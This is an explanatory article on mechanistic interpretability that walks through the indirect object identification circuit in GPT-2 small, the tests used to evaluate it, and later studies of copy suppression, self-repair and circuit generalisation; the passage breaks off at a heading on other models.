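# Reassessments of early landmark findings in mechanistic interpretability

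## What were the early findings, and what tools do their reassessments use?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes these weights little by little until the function gives good answers on example data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Engineers can look at every number inside a trained network and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

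Mechanistic interpretability owes much of its reputation to a few results that appeared between 2020 and 2023. Some were about image classifiers, others about language models, and one about a network that had learned to continue games of Othello. Other researchers have since repeated the experiments, changed the inputs, tried other networks and used different measurements, and have sometimes revised the original accounts. One short sentence can introduce most of the vocabulary needed to follow these disputes.

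### One sentence inside a language model

GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as most people would. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to find how the model does this. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), because the missing word is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink.

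GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token starts as a list of numbers, which the network updates in twelve successive steps called layers. The list at one position, as it changes from layer to layer, is that position's residual stream. Every part of the network takes its input from these streams and adds its output back into them.

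Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions. At the final "to", a head gives a weight to each token up to that point, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the stream at "to". GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, 144 in all. Researchers name them by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

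Each layer also contains neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at a single position, passes it through a fixed non-linear function (a common one turns negative values into zero) and adds to the stream in proportion to the result. A neuron fires when that result is high. Since neurons work on one position at a time, only the heads can move information from "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The image classifiers in the early studies have layers and neurons but no attention heads, and each neuron applies the same weights to every patch of the image.

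After the last layer, the network converts the stream at "to" into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a running sum, each logit is also a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write it out with one term for each head, one for each layer's block of neurons and one for the original token. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a single head contributed to the score for "Mary". In GPT-2 small this breakdown is only approximate, because the model rescales the stream just before the final conversion.

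Most work on this task uses the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". But the average probability of the right name was 49%, with the rest going to other words. A change inside the network can change one of these measures a lot and the other very little, so it matters which one a study reports.

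### Features, circuits and superposition

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering in three steps: taking a network apart, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Problems arise as early as the first step, when researchers have to choose the parts.

Many researchers take the basic unit to be the feature, a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, whereas its weights stay the same for all inputs. If the activations at one position are the coordinates of a point, a direction is a fixed mixture of those coordinates, and the point's distance along it gives the strength of the feature. "This name has already appeared" could be such a feature at the second "John". Nobody has a fully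 satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though they admitted it was slightly circular. Some later disagreements over whether a network "has" a feature are partly about what the word means.

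In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each seemed to represent one feature. They also showed one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a researcher has to disentangle 25 possible connections in a single weight. Attention heads can also be polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

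The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions, and when the features were rare enough, their directions pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, but the benefit of storing more features outweighs this interference as long as few features are present at once.

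A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose carries out a particular behaviour. In *Zoom In*, the parts are features joined by individual weights. In Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, they are 26 whole attention heads. A description of such a circuit can be right about which heads matter without explaining what happens inside each one.

Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for judging a circuit. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Completeness is whether the circuit contains every part the model uses, so that removing the same parts from both has similar effects. Minimality is whether every part of the circuit is needed. A circuit can be faithful without being complete. For example, GPT-2 small has spare heads that copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled. A circuit that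 omits the spares can score well on faithfulness but behave differently from the full model when the usual heads are removed from both.

If superposition is real, neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers need another way to divide the network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, the activity behind the cat-and-car neuron would split into one dictionary entry for cat faces and another for car fronts. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the aim as recovering the true features. Accurate rewriting does not guarantee that, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats dictionary entries as candidates that still need a causal test. SAEs came into wide use after most of the landmark findings,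 so they serve mainly to re-examine those findings.

### Reading a network and interfering with it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of legal Othello moves. They trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. Their best linear probe was wrong about 20.4% of the time. This was only about 6 percentage points better than the baseline, the score that a method gets where there is nothing to find. The baseline here was the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, which was wrong 26.7% of the time at best. Even a random network's activations carry some information about the moves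 it processes.

Even an excellent probe shows only that the information is present in the network. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to intervene in the network's computation.

The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a part's usual level of output. The team instead used averages over sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These averages preserve the information that a name appears at a given position, but not which name it is or that one name occurs twice. Ablation can also understate a part's importance. When an experimenter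 ablates one of the heads that normally copy "Mary" to the end, the spare heads make up some of the loss.

Activation patching, which is more selective, copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a procedure that fits the running example well.

1. Choose a second sentence that differs from the first in a controlled way, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John".
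2. Run the model on the second sentence and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the original sentence, but overwrite the output of one head with the saved value.
4. Record how far the logit difference moves from "Mary" towards "John", and repeat for the other heads.

Patching a head can change the answer only if the head carries something that differs between the two sentences. Here the correct name differs, but it is the first of the two names in both sentences. The experiment can therefore find heads that carry the name but will miss any that carry only its position. A different second sentence would turn up different heads. Every patching result depends on the inputs the researcher chose, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it does not show how the model behaves on other inputs.

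Two careful teams can also identify different parts of the same model as important if they copy in opposite directions. Copying from the altered run into the original tests whether a part is necessary, while copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. If either of two heads can do a job alone, disrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one repairs the answer. If the job requires both heads, disrupting either one ruins the answer, and restoring only one does not repair it.

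Papers often leave other assumptions unstated. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, lists three for patching: the parts under study account for every causal pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the chosen measure reflects the property of interest.

### The landmark findings in date order

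- **2020 to 2021, curve detectors and universality.** In the online journal *Distill*, Olah and colleagues and then Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, described a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own orientation, and Olah and colleagues also proposed universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits.
- **March 2022, induction heads.** Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that heads which continue repeated patterns (after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they favour "sat") may account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text.
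- **September 2022, superposition.** Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data can store more features than they have dimensions.
- **October 2022, Othello-GPT.** Li and colleagues reported that their network holds a non-linear representation of the board, and that changing this representation changes which moves the network predicts.
- **November 2022, the IOI circuit.** Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" with 26 attention heads in seven groups.
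- **January 2023, modular addition.** Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that small transformers learn to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, by turning them into rotations about a circle.

The evidence behind these claims was uneven, and the researchers often said so. Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests. *Curve Detectors*, by contrast, makes the strong claim that its neurons respond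 to curves themselves and not to something that merely accompanies them, respond to curves of many sizes and colours, have no meaningful second function, and together cover all orientations.

### Four verdicts

Later work can do four things to a finding, and the sections that follow use these four verdicts throughout.

A finding is *confirmed* when independent work, preferably with a different method or network, reaches the same result. It is *narrowed* when the result holds only under certain conditions. For example, if the 26 heads explained sentences of one pattern but failed on a slight rewording, the finding would be narrowed, and the original measurements would stand. A finding is *given a different explanation* when the measurements stand but a better account replaces the first one. For example, a probe may succeed because the network stores something closely related to what the researcher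 was looking for. A finding is *refuted* when the claim turns out to be false, either because the effect does not reappear or because a proper baseline produces it just as well.

How much a reassessment changes an early finding depends on what the first researchers claimed. Evidence that a mechanism explains less in large models than in small ones narrows a confident general claim, but it may only confirm a caution stated in the original paper. Popular retellings tend to drop such cautions, which can make a revision look like a reversal.

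Some of a paper's claims can also hold up while others fail. Olah and colleagues cited a precedent for their "speculative" claims about features, circuits and universality in the three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. His third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

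## What did the indirect object identification circuit explain, and which of its own tests did it fail?

Wang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that their tests support their account of how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" but "also point to remaining gaps in our understanding". Later researchers found more that the circuit leaves out, mostly adding to the incompleteness the team had already acknowledged.

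### The rule and the sentences

The team chose the task because the sentences are ordinary English and yet a short rule solves them. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and appears twice, while Mary, the indirect object, appears once. The rule has three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
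3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The 15 templates vary the story around this pattern. In one, two friends find an object, and in another, two people argue and one then speaks to the other. The team drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every word was one token long, so positions lined up from sentence to sentence. Each template came in two versions, one with the subject first and one with the indirect object first, so a model that always picked the first name would often be wrong.

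Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small reaches its average logit difference of 3.56 by using 26 attention heads to carry out the three-step rule. The circuit includes each head only at a particular position in the sentence, and contains 1.1% of the model's head-and-position pairs.

### One sentence through 26 heads

At each position, an attention head computes a query from the residual stream and compares it with keys computed from the stream at that position and all earlier ones. It attends most to the positions whose keys match the query and copies information, called values, from them. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by changing its queries, keys or values, and the IOI circuit uses all three routes.

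| Class | Heads | Position | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
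| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | one or both names |

At "went", the previous-token heads copy in information about the token just before it, so the stream there now records that "John" preceded "went".

Two classes of head detect the repetition at the second "John". The duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". The induction heads attend to "went", because the key there now matches "John". In a repeated phrase, an induction head would use this match to predict "went" again. In this circuit, its output instead signals that "John" has occurred before, and where.

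At the final "to", the four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend largely to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and pick up the signal left there. Their output changes the queries of the name movers so that the name movers attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy her name into the output.

The team also tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the repeated name (the token signal) or the location of that name's first occurrence (the position signal). To separate the two, the team patched in these heads' output from altered sentences. Swapping the two names in the opening clause ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") keeps the repeated name but changes where it first occurs. Substituting random names in the same pattern keeps the location but makes the name uninformative.

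Reversing the position signal alone moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means that the model now slightly preferred "John". Randomising the token signal alone only lowered it to 2.45. Reversing both gave −3.16, almost a mirror image of the normal result. Across all six combinations the team tried, a simple sum fits well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here "position" is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and "token" is 1, 0 or −1 for original, random or reversed. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. The pointer to a position in the sentence thus has more than twice the effect of the name. The pointer probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because lengthening the start of the sentence while keeping that distance constant left the logit difference at 3.57.

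Most of the position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the names produced less than 8% of that drop.

The other ten heads do not fit neatly into the three steps. The two negative name movers attend to "Mary" much as the name movers do, but they lower the model's score for that name. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training.

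The team found the eight backup heads by accident when they knocked out all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before the knockout now did most of the copying, and one of the negative heads, 10.7, began to help. The team guessed that the model learned this redundancy from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but said that both the reason and the mechanism were still unclear. Later researchers have offered other explanations of the backup and negative heads.

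The backup class is also loosely defined. Only four of its heads behave much like name movers, while the others split their attention between the two names or favour "John". Wang and colleagues wrote that they had "arbitrarily" kept the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, though they found that the exact choice made little difference to the circuit's behaviour. They give the total as 28 heads in the abstract on the ICLR 2023 website, so 26 is best read as an approximate count.

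### How the team found the heads

Ordinary activation patching cannot show whether a head affects the output directly or through other heads, because everything later in the network responds to the change. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which isolates one route from a single sender head to a receiver. The receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

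1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names. Save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's output taken from the three-name sentence. Hold every other attention head at its original output, and let the neurons recompute.
3. Save the input that reaches the receiver in this run.
4. Run the IOI sentence one last time, give the receiver the saved input, and let everything after it recompute.

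The change in the logit difference measures how much the sender matters along that route. Because no name repeats in the three-name sentence, the swap removes any useful information the head normally carries. The team averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

They started at the output and worked backwards. With the final residual stream as the receiver, disrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and disrupting 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They then used the queries of the name movers as receivers and found the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing the values of those heads led them to the two clearest duplicate-token heads and the two clearest induction heads, and tracing the keys of the induction heads led them to the previous-token heads. A separate search through the keys of the S-inhibition heads added 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which they called "fuzzy"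 because these heads spread their attention over several tokens.

Path patching shows that a head matters and by which route, but not what the head does. To test whether the name movers copy names in general, the team simulated each head attending perfectly to a name and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was for more than 95% of names, against less than 20% for an average head. The negative heads pass a reversed version of the same test, scoring 98% against 12% for an average head.

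The team tested the earlier heads on sequences of random tokens, repeated once. The two previous-token heads had the highest scores in the model for attending to the token before. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token. This is good evidence that the labels also describe what these heads do outside the 15 templates. The fuzzy head 0.10 did not show up in the test, although it does attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name in ordinary text. The team ran out of time for some planned checks of the duplicate-token and induction heads' weights, so those labels rest on attention patterns and interventions.

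Path patching became a standard tool. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, also at Redwood Research, generalised it in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) into a way to state and test the claim that a behaviour depends only on certain paths. They wrote that the field had no consensus on how to evaluate such claims.

### Three criteria, stated exactly

M is the full model and C is a circuit. To run C alone, the team replaced the output of every head outside it, at every position, with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. They computed a separate average for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. F(C) is the resulting average logit difference across the IOI sentences, and F(M) is the same average for the unmodified model. Below, "∖" means "without".

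- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit. This quantity is the incompleteness score.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some subset K of the other heads for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large. In other words, once K is gone, losing v as well makes a real difference.

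Completeness is a stricter condition than faithfulness, which is the special case where K is empty. Wang and colleagues motivated it with an invented model that contains two identical chains of parts, C1 and C2, running in parallel. An OR joins their results, so the model gives the right answer if either chain works.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one chain works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who finds only C1 has a perfectly faithful circuit, since F(C1) and F(M) are both 3. Removing K = C1 from both leaves an empty circuit, which scores 0, and a model that still has C2, which scores 3. The incompleteness score is therefore 3, so the researcher knows something is missing.

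The combined circuit, C1 and C2 together, passes the minimality test only because the definition lets K, the set of parts removed first, vary. If v is a part of C1, removing v from the combined circuit changes nothing, because C2 still works. Once C2 is gone, removing v breaks the only chain left, and the score falls from 3 to 0.

According to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, OR arrangements are the main reason automated searches return incomplete circuits. Most such searches disrupt parts of a normal run and keep those whose disruption worsens performance. Applied to the two chains, this kind of search can discard C1 because C2 does the same job, then keep C2 because no backup remains. Searches that start from a disrupted run and restore parts find both chains, but they can miss parts of an AND arrangement, in which every input is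 needed. Chen and colleagues also found that OR arrangements in language models typically link backup paths for the same function, as the backup name movers appear to do.

### The scores

The 26-head circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's score of 3.56. Wang and colleagues therefore said that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, but this figure later turned out to depend on how the experimenter removes the other heads.

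Every head passed the minimality test, but the test was easy to pass. The team could choose a different set K of other heads to remove first for each head it tested, and the smallest effects were still only about 1% of the original logit difference. With all the name movers and negative heads already removed, removing either of two backup heads, 9.0 or 11.9, lowered the circuit's score from 0.45 to 0.41. Because the measure ignores the sign of the change, a head can also pass when removing it helps. Name mover 9.6 passed this way, since removing it after the other two name movers raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11. The test does rule out heads with no effect, which is what the team claimed for it.

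The circuit had difficulty with the completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the team sampled them in three ways. Removing random subsets and then whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The team then built subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as large as possible. Removing the worst of these subsets made the two behave very differently, with an incompleteness score of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit's faithfulness figure is also 87%, but the match is a coincidence, and a higher incompleteness score is worse.

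The greedy subsets mix heads from different classes. One contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not tell from these mixtures what the circuit was missing, and left the question to future work.

The full circuit did worse on the faithfulness test than a simpler one. Wang and colleagues built this simpler circuit, which they called naive, by dropping the negative heads, the backup heads and the three fuzzy heads. That left 13 heads, half the original number. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1 and the full circuit's was 0.46, which they called comparable. The full circuit probably did worse partly because it includes the negative heads, which lower its logit difference. When the team removed both of them, the logit difference rose to 4.07.

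The smaller, naive circuit did worse when the team removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, because the full model had backup heads that compensated and the naive circuit had none. On the greedy test, the most demanding one, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. Faithfulness alone would have favoured the naive circuit, which had half the heads, so the evidence for including the extra heads comes from the two milder completeness tests.

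### What the circuit left unexplained

All these scores are for 26 heads plus every neuron in the model, because the team never knocked out the neurons when running the circuit. In a separate experiment, the team knocked out the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons in each layer. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP did little damage, but knocking out all eleven later ones together gave a logit difference of −1.1, so the model could no longer do the task. The neurons are therefore essential to the task in some way that the three-step account does not mention. The team argued that heads were the natural place to start, since only heads can move a name from one position to another.

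Wang and colleagues also did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Those heads connect the detection of the repeated name to the choice of the other one, so the explanation is missing a step in the middle. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up in size, they found that a small set of heads again acted directly on the output, but some did not attend to either name.

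The last test checked a prediction of the explanation. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should do worse when "Mary" is repeated too. The team inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening and John's gift. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the normal sentences, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. In a control where the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the errors came from repeating "Mary" rather than from adding a sentence.

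The prediction held, but GPT-2 small still preferred the right name in more than three-quarters of cases. The three-step rule discards both names when both are repeated, which leaves no answer, so something else must be separating Mary from John in those sentences. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the sentences they had used to find the circuit. They added that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

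## Does the indirect object account cover all the parts, other prompts and other models?

Wang and colleagues could only guess at the role of ten of their 26 heads. They suggested that the two negative name movers, which lower the score for "Mary", help the model hedge its predictions, and that dropout had produced the eight backup name movers. Later researchers followed up both guesses, tried the circuit on other sentences and looked for it in other models.

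### The heads that lower the right answer

In 2023 Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published *Copy Suppression*, a study of head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers. They found that the head has one main role on ordinary text. When earlier layers are predicting a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score.

In the IOI sentence, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 act one layer before head 10.7, so they have already added "Mary" to the stream at the final "to". Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream, and the query matches the key at "Mary", so the head attends there and lowers the score for "Mary". It would do the same to any word the model was about to repeat, name or not. McDougall and colleagues estimated that this account explains 76.9% of the head's effect in GPT-2 small. They also found that copy suppression improves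 the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right, which supports the guess about hedging.

The original measurements still hold, but copy suppression explains them differently. The head is not specific to names, and it lowers the score of "Mary" because earlier heads favour "Mary". If earlier layers favoured both names, the same kind of head might even help the model predict "Mary". Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found this in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Both names already have high scores when Pythia's copy-suppression heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that has occurred more often, which is "John".

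### Self-repair and the backup heads

Wang and colleagues saw near-complete compensation when they knocked out the name movers, an effect researchers call self-repair. Copy suppression accounts for some of it. With the name movers gone, the stream at "to" predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress and lowers the score for "Mary" by less. This would explain why 10.7 had seemed to start helping. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on the IOI task to copy suppression, which leaves most of it to other mechanisms.

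Backup behavior can develop without dropout. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer in language models trained without dropout, a later layer compensated. They called this the hydra effect. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small, which could be tested by training the same model with and without it.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablated single heads on general text, in models of several families and sizes. They found self-repair in all of these families, but later parts usually restored only some of the lost effect, and on some prompts they overshot. Two of the mechanisms they identified involve no spare heads. In one, removing a head's output can change the size of the stream, and the rescaling step just before the final conversion to logits then enlarges the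 remaining contributions. In the other, a small set of neurons pushes the score back up.

Removing a head therefore does not typically lead to the near-complete repair seen in the IOI experiment. Researchers have confirmed in many models that other parts compensate, but they have not confirmed the dropout explanation, and a class of eight dedicated backup heads seems too simple a description of the cause.

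### What happens when both names repeat

When Wang and colleagues wrote sentences in which "Mary" occurs twice, they tested only the full model on them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on them too. They wrote 200 prompts of each of three kinds:

- ordinary IOI sentences;
- sentences with a second "Mary", in which the words "Mary was happy" come between the trip to the store and John's gift;
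- sentences with a third "Mary", which also add "Mary sat on a bench" at that point.

They defined faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. A perfect score is 1, and a score above 1 means the circuit prefers "Mary" more strongly than the model does.

| Sentences | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness | Enlarged circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
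| Ordinary | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – | – |
| Two Marys | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 | 0.77 |
| Three Marys | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 | 0.79 |

The original circuit did well on sentences that its rule cannot solve. On sentences that mention Mary three times, its logit difference was more than two and a half times the full model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers run a circuit on its own.

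1. In the full model, duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repetition at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John".
2. The circuit includes these heads only at the second "John", since that was the only repeated name in the sentences Wang and colleagues used to find it.
3. To run the circuit alone, the experimenter replaces everything outside it with averages. This wipes out the signal from the second "Mary".
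4. The S-inhibition heads at the final "to" now receive a repetition signal only for "John", and they turn the name movers away from "John".
5. The name movers attend to "Mary", and the circuit gives the right answer.

The team called this S2 hacking, after the usual label for the second occurrence of the subject. The experimenter decides in advance which repetition counts, so the circuit does not have to distinguish between the two names. Ordinary IOI sentences cannot reveal the problem because they repeat only one name.

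Attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 show a similar change. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 strongly favour the second "John" even in the full model, which may be how the model still gets most of these sentences right.

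Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original search on the new sentences and found that the same name movers, S-inhibition heads and earlier heads mattered, with no new ones. The circuit lacked connections from the extra Marys to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Adding ten connections for the second "Mary", and ten more for the third, brought the circuit's logit difference down towards the model's. The team concluded that the circuit generalises "surprisingly well", because the enlarged circuits contain all 26 original heads and no others. The original 110 connections make up 92% of the connections in the circuit for two Marys and 85% in the one for three.

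The overlap figures are limited evidence of reuse because the team built the enlarged circuits by adding to the original one, so its connections were bound to be there. The 100% figure also counts a head as the same part at every position, whereas Wang and colleagues counted a head at each position as a separate part. By their standard, the duplicate-token heads at the second "Mary" are new. Better evidence for reuse is that the fresh search found no other important heads. The enlarged circuits still fall more than 20% short of the model's logit difference.

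Nainani and colleagues also leave to later work a fuller account of how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the enlarged circuit for two Marys do better when "Mary" comes before "John". They suspect that previous-token head 2.2 causes this, since it attends mostly to whichever name came first, while the other previous-token head, 4.11, treats the two names alike.

### One circuit per sentence

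Name order also turned up in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), which used a different method to trace a separate circuit for each sentence. The method starts with the parts that directly affect the score for the right name. When one of these is a head attending from one token to another, the method splits the attention score into contributions from each earlier part, and splits those further along directions derived from the head's own weights. It then removes the largest contributions until the head no longer attends to that token. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention, and the method repeats the process on the heads that produced them. It needs only one run of the model and no second sentence to patch from.

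The team used 15 wordings and both orders of the names, and compared circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean groups according to name order, and wording made little visible difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many small groups that followed the wording.

Most of the signals in the two GPT-2 groups were similar, but name mover 9.9 received very different ones. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the features match. When the indirect object comes first, it cannot be the second item, so the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure, though head 9.9 still copies the name.

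A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In GPT-2 small, only 63% of the signals passed their test of whether a description fits better than chance. The grouping by name order comes from the signals themselves, so it does not depend on the descriptions.

Wang and colleagues had mixed both name orders in their data and looked for one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that a single circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be two mechanisms combined. They ran a standard automated search on mixed examples of two unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, the circuit for a mixture of addition and remembering which object is in which box scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The addition circuit alone scored −0.17 on the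 boxes, so the tasks use different mechanisms.

They then looked for the same problem within IOI. They wrote variants with three people, with an extra sentence about Mary, in the passive, with letters instead of names, and with the names in either order. For each variant they found a circuit and tested whether it worked on a related variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs of circuits passed in one direction only, and one pair failed in both.

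When the test passes in only one direction, the mechanism for the first variant may include the mechanism for the second, or the two may only partly overlap. Failure in both directions is stronger evidence of different mechanisms, but it happened only once in GPT-2 small. Some variants were also hard for the model, which scored 60.8% with three people and 68.4% with the extra sentence about Mary.

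The studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Nainani and colleagues counted heads and found that the same ones recur. Rai and colleagues scored sets of connections, which carry over only partly from one variant to another. Franco and colleagues compared the signals sent along connections and found that they changed when the names swapped places. The claim that 26 heads account for most of what attention heads contribute on these sentences holds up fairly well, but the studies have narrowed the claim that those heads carry out one procedure.

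### The same task in other models

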